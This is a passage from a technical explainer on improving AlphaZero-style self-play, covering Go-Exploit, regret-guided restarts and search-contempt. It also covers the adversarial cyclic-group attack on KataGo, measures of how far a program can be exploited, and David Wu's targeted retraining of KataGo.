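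The archive can hold either positions reached in play or positions reached in search. In the first case, the program adds every unfinished position from its training games and keeps either all of them or only the most recent. In the second, 50 separate processes play complete games from the normal start and add every unfinished position in their search trees, and the archive keeps either the most recent positions or a random sample of all those added so far.

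Starting games from searched positions matters most for errors like those at D and E. White never plays E, but E is in the search tree, so Go-Exploit can start a game there, and White loses. D is also in the tree, because Black's search gave it about 3 of 800 visits. Once a game starts after D, Black can win it even if the winning sequence lies far beyond what the original search could reach.

Such starts are rare, because a game with 80 turns and 800 visits per turn can add as many as 64,000 positions to the archive, and only one of them is D. Even if every archived game passes through A, only about one restart in 64,000 begins after D. Over the 44 million games of AlphaZero's chess training, that is still almost 700 games.

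Trudeau and Bowling trained each version 30 times in Connect Four, with 100 visits per move, and in 9×9 Go, with 400 visits. By the end of training, the four variants of Go-Exploit scored between 59% and 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and between 64% and 67% in Go. A third of the way through training, their scores in Go were higher, between 75% and 80%.

To compare the evaluators, Trudeau and Bowling had the final networks play 500 games from the normal start. They measured the squared difference between each rating and the game's result. For each searched position, they played a separate game from that position, without exploration noise or random move choice.

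| Program | Connect Four, played | Connect Four, searched | 9×9 Go, played | 9×9 Go, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Go-Exploit, all played positions | 0.161 | 0.136 | 0.227 | 0.179 |
| Go-Exploit, recent played positions | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Go-Exploit, sample of searched positions | 0.170 | 0.127 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| Go-Exploit, recent searched positions | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

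The best variant in each column reduced the loss by 23–33%. The result for played positions is surprising because the test games started from the normal starting position, as did all of AlphaZero's training games but few of Go-Exploit's.

These losses measure how well each network predicted the results of its own games, not how accurate it was against perfect play. An error like the one at A, where both sides miss the same refutation, would therefore not add to the loss. A network would also get a lower loss if its games were more predictable. The head-to-head wins make it unlikely that predictability explains everything, but we can't tell from them how many errors like D's remain.

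Trudeau and Bowling also added KataGo's random openings and branching to their version of AlphaZero for Connect Four. This version learned slightly faster, but not nearly as fast as Go-Exploit. Adding KataGo's branching to Go-Exploit made little difference, perhaps because restarts already had most of the same effect. They did not run this comparison in Go.

### Better coverage or more game results

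Go-Exploit's advantage has at least two possible causes. It visits more distinct positions, especially late in the game, and it plays shorter games. Each game provides only one independent result, so shorter games provide more independent results for the same number of positions.

Each training step used 4,096 new positions. In Connect Four, AlphaZero completed about 147 games per step, or 28 positions per game, while every variant of Go-Exploit completed more than 323. In 9×9 Go, AlphaZero completed about 75 games per step and Go-Exploit more than 147. Go-Exploit therefore got about twice as many independent game results from the same number of positions.

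This could improve the evaluator without changing coverage. If White wins 60% of games from some common type of position, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points with 100 games and about 3.5 with 200. But extra results from common positions won't improve the evaluation of a position like D unless the network generalises to it.

All the variants play shorter games, so comparing them gives some evidence about coverage. In Connect Four, archives of searched positions led to more distinct positions at every depth than archives of played ones, and the programs that used them learned faster. Halfway through training, the variant with recent searched positions scored 57% and 60% against the two variants that used played positions. By the end, its scores had fallen to between 51% and 53%. In 9×9 Go, the variants with played positions learned slightly faster. Coverage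 probably helped in Connect Four, but the choice of archive mattered much less than having one.

Other evidence suggests that extra game results are valuable in themselves. KataGo searches most moves in its training games only briefly and gives a random minority a full search, so it finishes more games with the same computation. Without this technique, called playout cap randomization, KataGo needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength. Adding the technique to Go-Exploit in Connect Four sped up learning further, which suggests that game results were still scarce. But the benefit depends on the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tried a similar scheme and dropped it, partly because chess games are shorter and their results take less computation to produce.

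A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of restarts from the effect of having more independent results. AlphaZero could play twice as many games from the normal start and train on only half the positions from each. It would then have about as many independent results as Go-Exploit but no restarts. Trudeau and Bowling did not run this experiment. They attribute the more accurate evaluator to both causes, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

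Go-Exploit may also benefit from less randomness in its games. Restarts already provide variety, so most variants worked best with fewer randomly chosen moves than AlphaZero needed. In 9×9 Go, however, three of the four variants used a higher exploration constant in the search, so they were not clearly less exploratory overall.

### Choosing positions by regret

With uniform sampling, many restarts begin from positions that the program already plays well. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* starts about half its games from archived positions, usually favouring those where the search substantially changed the evaluator's rating. Each restarted game follows a plausible branch that the original game did not take. The project reports only the strength of its whole system, so the contribution of these restarts is unknown.

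Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, rank positions by how badly the program's ratings disagreed with the result of the game. For position $s_t$ in a game that ends at $s_T$ with result $z$, their method, RGSC, defines the regret as

$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V_{\text{selected}}(s_i)-z\big)^2.$$

Here $V_{\text{selected}}(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose at $s_i$. The formula averages the squared error over the rest of the game, so a misjudgment that lasts for many moves counts more than one the search corrects a move later.

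Suppose White plays the losing move B and the search values at the next three positions are +0.4, +0.4 and -0.6, all from White's point of view. White then loses the game, which scores -1. The squared errors are 1.96, 1.96 and 0.16, and the final position adds zero. The regret of the first position is their sum divided by 3, or 1.36. The third position's regret is only 0.16, because its search value is much closer to the final score.

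Regret measures how far results differ from the evaluator's ratings. A position can therefore get a high regret even if the evaluator correctly rates it as a draw, because White may later blunder and lose. At a position like A in the small game tree, the results match the mistaken rating, so the regret is low and RGSC cannot directly detect the error.

### The ranking network and the buffer

The program can calculate regret only for positions in finished games. Tsai and colleagues add two outputs to the AlphaZero network so that searched positions can be included too. The first output estimates a position's regret. Exact values are hard to learn because most positions have a regret near zero, and the few high values fall as training corrects the errors behind them. The second output therefore gives each position a score $\gamma_s$ that only has to rank positions in the right order.

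The program converts the scores for a set of positions $S$ into probabilities,

$$\rho(s) = \frac{e^{\gamma_s}}{\sum_{s' \in S} e^{\gamma_{s'}}},$$

and trains the ranking output with the loss

$$L = -\log \sum_{s \in S} \rho(s)\,e^{\mathcal{R}(s)}.$$

The loss falls as more probability goes to the positions with the highest regret. For two positions with regrets of 1.36 and 0.16, equal probabilities give a loss of -0.93. Giving the first position 90% of the probability lowers the loss to -1.29.

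The ranking output scores the positions in a game and in its search trees, and the program picks the one with the highest score. If that position occurred in the game, the program calculates its regret; otherwise, it uses the network's estimate. The position enters a buffer of 100 positions if there is room or if its regret is higher than the lowest in the buffer.

Half of the training games start from the empty board and half from positions in this buffer. The chance of drawing a position is proportional to its regret raised to the tenth power, so a position with twice the regret of another is drawn about 1,000 times as often. After each restarted game, the program averages the old regret with the new one. If the position with a regret of 1.36 next produces a game with a regret of 0.2, its stored value drops to 0.78. The program therefore keeps restarting from a position while the games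 from it produce high regret, and gradually does so less often once they don't.

The ranking output picked positions with higher regret than the direct estimate did, and programs that used it played better in all three games tested. But Tsai and colleagues could check the ranking only on positions from finished games, because searched positions that no game reached had no true regret to compare with. It is therefore unclear how well the network ranks the positions it was meant to add.

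### How much regret-guided restarts help

Tsai and colleagues trained AlphaZero, Go-Exploit and RGSC on 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex. They used the Go-Exploit variant that archives recently played positions. All three programs had small networks, searched with 200 visits per move and trained on equal numbers of positions. The Elo differences below come from games against an AlphaZero network saved halfway through training. The percentages are win rates against established programs, including KataGo for Go.

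| Game | RGSC's lead over AlphaZero | RGSC's lead over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero against outside programs | Go-Exploit against outside programs | RGSC against outside programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 Elo | 96 Elo | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 Elo | 50 Elo | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 Elo | 122 Elo | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

On average, RGSC was 77 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit. A 77 Elo lead corresponds to scoring about 61%. With these small networks, RGSC took about 25% longer per round of training, so its advantage would be somewhat smaller for equal computing time. With a 15-block network, the extra time was only about 3%.

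Go-Exploit ended about 13 Elo below AlphaZero on average in Tsai and colleagues' tests, although it had clearly beaten AlphaZero in Trudeau and Bowling's tests. Training length probably explains part of the difference. Trudeau and Bowling used about 3.7 million positions in 9×9 Go, while Tsai and colleagues used 48 million. Go-Exploit led early in the longer runs too, but its lead disappeared as training went on. Tsai and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling becomes less useful once the program has few unfamiliar positions left. Go-Exploit's lead also shrank in Trudeau and Bowling's experiment, which fits this explanation.

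The ranking of the two programs also depends on the opponent. Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero against outside programs in all three games, though the difference in Othello was well within the margin of error. An older AlphaZero network may share some of the newer one's mistakes and so fail to exploit them. The gap could also be chance, because Tsai and colleagues repeated each experiment only twice per game.

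The second experiment is more informative about ordinary self-play. It started from a 15-block network that AlphaZero had trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours on 9×9 Go. This network won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After 40 more rounds of training with each method, AlphaZero reached 70.2%, Go-Exploit 69.2% and RGSC 78.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Ordinary self-play had almost stopped improving the network, but the network could still learn a good deal from better-chosen positions.

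This result also bears on the question Trudeau and Bowling left open. Go-Exploit's restarts also shorten games but produced no gain here, so having more independent results is unlikely to explain RGSC's improvement. The choice of positions probably mattered more at this late stage. But Tsai and colleagues did not match the number of games per round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage.

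### Whether the restarts correct the mistakes

Tsai and colleagues recorded each position's regret when it entered the buffer and again when it left. The average fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello, and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex. They take these drops as confirmation that the program corrected its mistakes.

Some of the fall would happen without any learning. A position enters the buffer because its regret was unusually high, and part of that may come from one unlucky game. The next game from the same position will tend to have lower regret, just as the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Measuring the effect of learning would require replaying the positions with the old network as well.

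The individual examples are better evidence. In one 9×9 Go position, White could win only by creating a seki, where neither player can capture the other's stones and whoever plays there first loses their own. RGSC's win rate from this position against an AlphaZero network rose from 47% to more than 90% after a few rounds of training. In another position with the same pattern, its win rate rose from 47% to 85%. The program had apparently learned something about the pattern rather than just one sequence of moves. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often training on one position transfers to others.

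### Search-contempt: hiding the refutation from the search

More random move choice makes training games more varied, but it doesn't favour positions that the program misjudges. *Search-contempt* makes the search favour such positions. In computer chess, contempt means assuming that the opponent is weaker than the program. Here, the search spends only a few visits looking for a good reply by the opponent, then assumes that the opponent will keep choosing among the replies examined so far.

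The search applies ordinary PUCT wherever it is the current player's turn. At a position where the opponent moves, it uses PUCT for only the first $N_{\text{scl}}$ visits. After that it freezes the distribution of those visits and picks every later reply $a$ with probability

$$\frac{N_{\text{scl}}(s,a)}{N_{\text{scl}}},$$

where $N_{\text{scl}}(s,a)$ is the number of early visits that reply received. Suppose the limit is 5, and Black's first five visits go four times to one reply and once to another. The search will then choose these replies in a ratio of four to one, however badly they turn out for Black. If neither is the refutation, White's search will never see it.

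In the earlier chess example, the raw network rated the position after White's pawn push to d6 at 0.004 instead of -0.82. A rook move would have kept the game level.

Suppose Black's first five visits miss the strong reply and return 0.004 each. If an ordinary search then finds that reply and spends the next 45 visits on it, each returning -0.82, the average for the pawn push falls to -0.74. White plays the rook move instead, so the misjudged position never occurs. With search-contempt, those 45 visits go to replies that Black has already tried. The average can stay slightly above 0, so White pushes the pawn. On the next turn, Black searches its own moves without the restriction and has a good chance of finding the strong reply. The game's result can then correct the rating of the position after d6.

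This makes search-contempt well suited to errors like the one at E. It has no such advantage at D, because assuming that White will reply weakly does not remove the evaluator's underestimate of Black's own chances. That assumption might make D look better by chance, but the method does not target such cases.

However, White deliberately plays a bad move, so if White loses, the sound positions before that move are labelled as losses too. If the policy network learns from the visit counts, as in AlphaZero, it will learn to prefer the push until the evaluator's rating falls. A system that trains with search-contempt may need to correct its policy target, as KataGo does for forced visits.

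### The match behind the 70 Elo

*Search-contempt* tests the method on an existing Leela Chess Zero network. With ordinary search and little randomness, nearly all self-play chess games are draws, which the paper describes as poor training data. Choosing moves more randomly raised the ratio to 1.38 decisive games per draw. Search-contempt with a limit of 5 reached the same ratio with much less randomness.

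The paper then reports a match between these two settings, with 1,000 visits per move on both sides. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of about 70 Elo. With only 100 games, the 95% interval is roughly 20 to 120 Elo, so search-contempt was probably stronger, but by an uncertain margin.

The match shows that search-contempt can produce decisive games at a higher level of play than extra randomness does. It doesn't show whether a network learns more from those games, because no new network was trained with the method. The paper calls its plan for the number of visits and games "speculative". It estimates that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as common in the new games, but from a quick scan that did not count the evaluator's errors. The suggestion that search-contempt could make programs harder to attack is also untested.

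The method has had a clearer success in odds chess, where the stronger player starts without a piece. In games without a queen against a fixed opponent, ordinary search scored 35% with 800 visits but only 25% with 20,000, while search-contempt scored 58% and 82% at the same visit counts. Assuming mistakes is reasonable there because a weaker opponent does miss replies, but search-contempt can still assume too many mistakes. In the forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Mcgowan describes a later version that spends part of its visits on ordinary search to prevent most of the blunders caused by the low limit.

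### Positions that no restart reaches

An archive can hold only positions that some game or search has already reached. When Go-Exploit archives searched positions, the processes that fill the archive always play from the normal start, so it holds only positions within a single search of a position from one of those games.

In the earlier example, Black has to make five moves in a row that each look 0.4 worse than the alternative. The first of them gets about 3 of the 800 visits. Three visits add at most three positions to the tree, so the search gets no further than Black's second move. The archive can therefore hold the start of the line, but not the position where Black's win becomes visible.

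An archive of played positions can build on earlier restarts, but progress along a particular line is very slow. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit added about 28 positions per game, so if the archive keeps only recent positions, each one starts about 0.03 games on average before it is replaced. If Black then has a 0.4% chance of making the next required move, the line gets one move longer about once for every 8,000 archived copies of the position. Extending it by four moves this way is practically impossible. This estimate applies to one exact line, not to a whole type of position.

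Regret helps once a game has produced a surprising result, because the program can then return to the position until it learns the right play. Before that, each of Black's five moves looks bad, and Black usually gets the poor result that the evaluator predicted. The regret stays low, so RGSC does not prioritise exploring the line further unless its network detects a similarity to another mistake. People can skip the sequence by setting up the final position by hand, but they must know which position to choose.

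## The cyclic attack on KataGo: positions that self-play did not produce

A second program can find positions that KataGo misjudges, so nobody has to pick them by hand. Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a chain of the victim's stones that forms a ring around other stones. Such rings are very rare in normal play, and KataGo greatly overestimates their safety.

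### Liberties, capture and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group is alive, or permanently safe, if it encloses two separate empty areas, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but the last stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Players score the points they occupy or surround, so losing a large group usually loses the game.

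The position below is a made-up example in which a black ring (B) surrounds eight white stones (W). White's outer stones are safe.

```
W W W . W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W . W B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The ring's only liberty is the empty point at the top, and the inner white group's only liberty is the point in the centre. If Black moves first, a stone in the centre captures the eight white stones and saves the ring. If White moves first, a stone at the top captures all sixteen black stones. The cyclic attack leads KataGo into a larger and slower version of this race, and KataGo plays elsewhere when it needs to save the ring.

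### How the attack unfolds

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones were dead by normal standards, meaning that White could not save them if Black tried to capture them. White otherwise stayed close to the edges and let Black dominate the centre. The expert suspects that this made KataGo more willing to ignore White's later moves there.

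From move 74, White gradually surrounded Black's stones in that quarter. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones formed a ring around White's small group. Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thinks that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo didn't, and after move 189 the ring could not be saved.

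In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, a rating above +0.98, for most of the game. The rating often collapses just one move before the capture. In some games, it swings wildly between winning and losing before collapsing.

### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary learns from won and lost games, much as AlphaZero does. But its opponent is KataGo with fixed weights, and the adversary trains only on positions where it is to move, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues call this method victim-play.

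The adversary also uses a different search. In self-play, the search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. A move that loses to correct play can therefore get a high value if KataGo tends to answer it wrongly. This method leaves out KataGo's own search. A more exact version runs that search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes.

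The adversary started with random weights and a small network of 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the final victim. It would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so its first opponent was an early KataGo network without search. Each time the adversary won often enough, Wang and colleagues moved it on to a later network or, once it had reached the latest one, gave that network more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

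Their first adversary used a different trick. It secured one corner, placed a few stones in KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules the stray stones stopped most of KataGo's area from counting. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. KataGo had trained on these rules, but after its last move it still predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that some Go players nonetheless doubted whether this was a real flaw, since two people would have agreed that the stray stones were dead.

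The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. Training a new adversary against the patched program produced the cyclic attack.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the at least 15,881 days that KataGo's network had taken. The adversary needed only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but the later games took a lot of computation because of KataGo's long searches. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

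### Why more search does not stop it

The adversary made 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on expensive consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the attack's true win rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 83%, though even 58% would be remarkable against an opponent this strong.

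More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it on ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary. In each position, KataGo had made the losing move when searching with 1,600 visits. With 50,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in five of the positions, and with 500,000 visits, in eight.

Search also shaped the attack. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of them not rings. The same attack won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary relied mainly on rings from about 270 million steps, but its traps became deep enough to beat the longer search only near 500 million steps.

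As the adversary trained further, its traps became even deeper. When KataGo used 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after its last chance to escape. When the final adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

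The search has to reach the capture itself, because the evaluator rates most positions before it as winning for KataGo. White's capturing moves probably also have low priors, since the same network produces the priors and rates the ring as safe, so the search gives those moves few visits.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) presents a similar method for measuring how badly a program can lose. If one player never changes its strategy, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. The best solution is called a best response, a strategy that does as well as possible against that opponent.

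Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the way a program plays as first and second player, $b(\pi)$ a best response to $\pi$, and $u_i$ the average result for player $i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's exploitability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u_1(b(\pi_2),\pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1))\big].$$

Exploitability is 0 for a program that plays perfectly and 1 for a program that always loses to its best response. Nobody can calculate it exactly for Go, so Timbers and colleagues train an opponent with an AlphaZero-style search that queries the fixed program's policy whenever it is that program's turn. The trained opponent may be weaker than the best response, so its results give a lower bound. If it wins a share $w$ of its games over both colours, with no draws, the bound is $2w-1$. The cyclic attack's results imply that KataGo with 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least about 0.95.

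Timbers and colleagues tested the method on simple strategies in two-player limit poker, where the largest possible gain is known exactly. Their trained opponent achieved 97% of that gain against a player who always calls and about 90% against a random player. An earlier method with a hand-made evaluator achieved only 65% against the random player. So the trained opponent can miss some of a program's exploitability even when the program plays very simply.

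An opponent trained against a copy of AlphaZero for Go won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% when the network searched with 800 visits, which gives lower bounds on exploitability of 0.8 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. The successful attack on KataGo is stronger evidence that superhuman play can be exploited, because KataGo's strength is not in doubt.

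*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* treats the two attacks as distinct exploits and takes this as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable. Two separate successes do make it less likely that the vulnerability is an accident of KataGo's training. The evidence that the attacks exploit different flaws is weaker, because it comes largely from a single final board position in an early version of the Timbers paper that did not look like the capture of a large ring.

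### Amateurs, human attackers and other programs

The adversary is a weak Go player. One of Wang's co-authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner level. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues looked for this circular pattern because it shows that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing Go well with less computation.

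People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and played it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, when each made 100,000 visits per move. A sequence of moves memorised for one network is unlikely to have worked in all these games.

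Other players have since used cyclic attacks against three more strong Go programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained adversary does much worse against programs it has not trained on, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. In these games, its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. It also seems to have memorised how KataGo tends to play. Even after reaching a winning position, it often makes mistakes that KataGo doesn't exploit, and a program that plays differently may escape by chance without ever rating the ring as endangered. Human attackers usually close off such escapes, which probably explains why their version works on more programs.

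### Why neither side sets the trap in self-play

In the typical game, KataGo, playing Black, made its decisive mistake just before White's move 189. Saving the ring would have won the game, so the position after that move had a true value of +1 for Black. The move KataGo actually played led to a position with a true value of -1, but KataGo still estimated a high probability of winning. It overrated a line that it could choose for itself, and self-play usually corrects this kind of error.

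But the position comes up only if White prepares it over a hundred moves or more. In self-play, White also judges the ring safe, so surrounding it seems a waste of time, and the error survives by the entry rule from the small game tree. If White did surround a ring by accident, it might still overlook the capture and lose, and that result would support the mistaken rating.

Unlike move D in the small tree, which was winning, White's plan is bad, because until move 189 Black could defend with a simple move and win easily. White would avoid the plan even with a perfect evaluator. It works only against an opponent that will miss the defence, and the adversary could discover this because all its training results came from games against that opponent.

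Attacks that beat the latest KataGo network worked much less well against a very early, far weaker one. Wang and colleagues' expert thinks this is because the early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the endangered group. Stronger networks make fewer such moves, which is sensible in ordinary positions. Self-play may therefore have removed a habit that protected the program from attacks that rarely arose in training.

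### Too few rings, or the wrong kind of network?

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks that self-play doesn't produce enough cyclic groups for the network to learn them. Fights between large groups vary enormously, and many are difficult even for professionals, but ordinary fights are common enough that self-play provides a fair sample. Cyclic groups have a similar range of variations, since they differ in the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, whether the stones inside are alive, and how many liberties each group has. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over well enough to make up for the shortage of cyclic groups.

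If this explanation is right, KataGo should have many separate weaknesses involving rings, including some in positions that people find simple. Wu expects any one adversary to find only one or two of them, because it has little reason to look further once it is winning. Wang and colleagues also call positions with rings rare, but neither they nor Wu reports a count of rings in KataGo's training games.

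The rival explanation is that the network's structure makes rings hard to evaluate. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information about a group travels along it from stone to stone. Wu suggested that this information may go round a ring without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times. In the diagram, the black ring has one liberty. If the network counted it on each of three laps, the ring would appear to have three liberties and not need saving.

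KataGo receives liberty counts as a separate input, so miscounting is unlikely to be the whole problem. But a group's safety also depends on things the network has to compute, such as whether the surrounding stones can be captured.

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo's network responds to the ring itself. They took positions with a ring and broke it by changing or moving one or two stones, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of the network rated the original and altered positions very differently. A few channels in the 26th layer also responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect on those channels.

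This is good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgment, but it fits both explanations. A network whose structure cannot handle rings would respond this way, and so would one that could handle them but had learned the wrong rule from too few examples. Both may well contribute. Repeated counting would explain why KataGo overrates a ring's safety in particular, and the rarity of rings would explain why training did not correct the mistake.

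The adversary gives some evidence against the strongest version of the structural explanation. Its network is also convolutional, and much smaller than KataGo's, yet it learned to build rings and capture them. However, it may have learned only a narrow range of positions. In four of ten games that it lost, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. Wang and colleagues attribute some of these misses to its search, which predicted KataGo's moves without allowing for KataGo's own search.

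One experiment that could separate the two causes more clearly is to train the same network on many kinds of rings with correct results, then test it on kinds it has not seen. If it judges the new rings well, the original problem was mostly a lack of examples. Continued failure would suggest that the structure was the cause, though the examples could also have still been too few or too similar.

Another test is to train a network with a different structure on the same ordinary self-play data. If it makes the same mistake, convolution isn't necessary for the error. If it judges rings correctly, their rarity in the data isn't enough to explain KataGo's failure. If repeated counting causes the error, breaking the ring should change the rating most when counting the liberties again would make a doomed group look safe. This effect should appear even in fights that are otherwise familiar.

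The team that developed the attack did train convolutional networks that combine information from larger neighbourhoods, and the weakness remained. But they trained them on old KataGo self-play games, which contain few rings, so Wu's explanation predicts the same result. Later attempts to repair KataGo, including a test with a transformer network, come closer to the experiments described here.

### Is it fair to freeze the victim?

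KataGo played about a million training games against the adversary without learning from any of them, whereas a human who kept losing ring-shaped groups would soon start defending them. The adversary could also query KataGo's policy network throughout. Perhaps no program would hold up under such one-sided conditions.

Freezing a program so that an opponent can train against it exposes the program's mistakes without creating them. If the program played perfectly, an opponent that knew every reply in advance could still do no better than the result of perfect play on both sides. Perfect Go is out of reach, and Wang and colleagues accept that every Go program must have weak spots. They therefore count how much training it took to find the weakness as part of the result. A generally stronger program, trained for longer than KataGo, would also have beaten it but would have revealed little about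 its weak spots.

Freezing the victim also matches how people use these programs. Someone who downloads a KataGo network plays against fixed weights and can query it as often as they like. The human attackers needed far fewer queries. Pelrine learned from the adversary's recorded games and beat Leela Zero without playing a million practice games against it.

KataGo can fail even without an adversary. Wang and colleagues set up a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting its groups whenever White tries to separate them, and then capturing a large white group. People find this easy, but when KataGo played both sides with the same network, Black lost 40% of the games, even though White had no special knowledge of its opponent.

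The objection is stronger when applied to continued training. A frozen KataGo repeats its mistake in every game, but if KataGo trained on those losses, it would probably start to rate the rings correctly, at least in positions like those it lost.

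## Repairing KataGo: supplied positions, rounds of attack and a new architecture

David Wu was correcting KataGo's blind spots by adding positions to self-play well before anyone found the cyclic attack. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, a 2021 forum thread where he posts as lightvector, Wu asks players to send him files of corner openings that KataGo misjudges. About once a month he adds these files to the training run. KataGo then starts some self-play games from positions in the files and plays them to the end. If a position follows a good move that KataGo would normally overlook, the results raise the move's rating, just as if KataGo had found the move itself.

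Starting games from supplied positions tests for errors like the one at D in the small game tree, where Black never chooses to enter the misjudged position. Whoever supplies D only has to suspect that it deserves attention, because the label still comes from the rules of the game.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that KataGo eventually started 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that rarely arise in ordinary self-play. This improved its play in the Flying Dagger, a tricky corner opening. Wu used the same method for small boards. He trained KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* for several months on 9×9 games from many different starting positions, and on that board it is much stronger than the main networks. It is still far from perfect. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview from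 the All Things Go podcast, Wu says that the network gives many side lines a winning chance of around 70%, although every such position is really either won or lost.

### A week of training on one problem

Wu's most ambitious repair concerned a single position, the 120th problem in Igo Hatsuyoron, a collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Its main line contains a hanezeki, a shape in which more than a dozen connected stones are one move from capture, but the opponent can't take them yet because capturing them too early loses a larger fight. This shape almost never appears in ordinary games, and every strong program of the time misjudged it badly.

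In a 2019 post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, Wu describes training KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors, starting from his strongest existing network. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games that kept KataGo's general skill intact. Of the games devoted to the problem, about one in six started from the original position. The rest started from positions in lines that people had analysed earlier or that KataGo had preferred in the first days of training.

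Wu chose starting positions so that each turn number was roughly equally likely. The number of recorded variations grows quickly with depth, so a uniform choice would have picked mostly positions in which the game was nearly over. He also set komi to whatever KataGo considered fair in the starting position, plus a small random amount, so that one point can decide the game. If White were going to win by 30 points anyway, a one-point mistake would not change the result and the evaluator would learn nothing from it.

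KataGo received no human evaluations or recommended moves. It still found most of the surprising tactics that people had discovered. One of the strangest, a move known as the guzumi, it found only in the last few days of training. It could also tell apart large fights that differed by a single liberty. In the best line known to human analysts, Black won by 3 points. KataGo departed from that line in three places and expected White to win by 1 or 2.

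Wu did not claim to have solved the problem. In some lines the new network's ratings were far from the value he found by playing the line out, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Volunteers then continued the training for months. By February 2022 they had a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by one point, according to the interviewer in Go Magic's adaptation of the podcast. Wu describes this as the volunteers' work and has not followed all of it.

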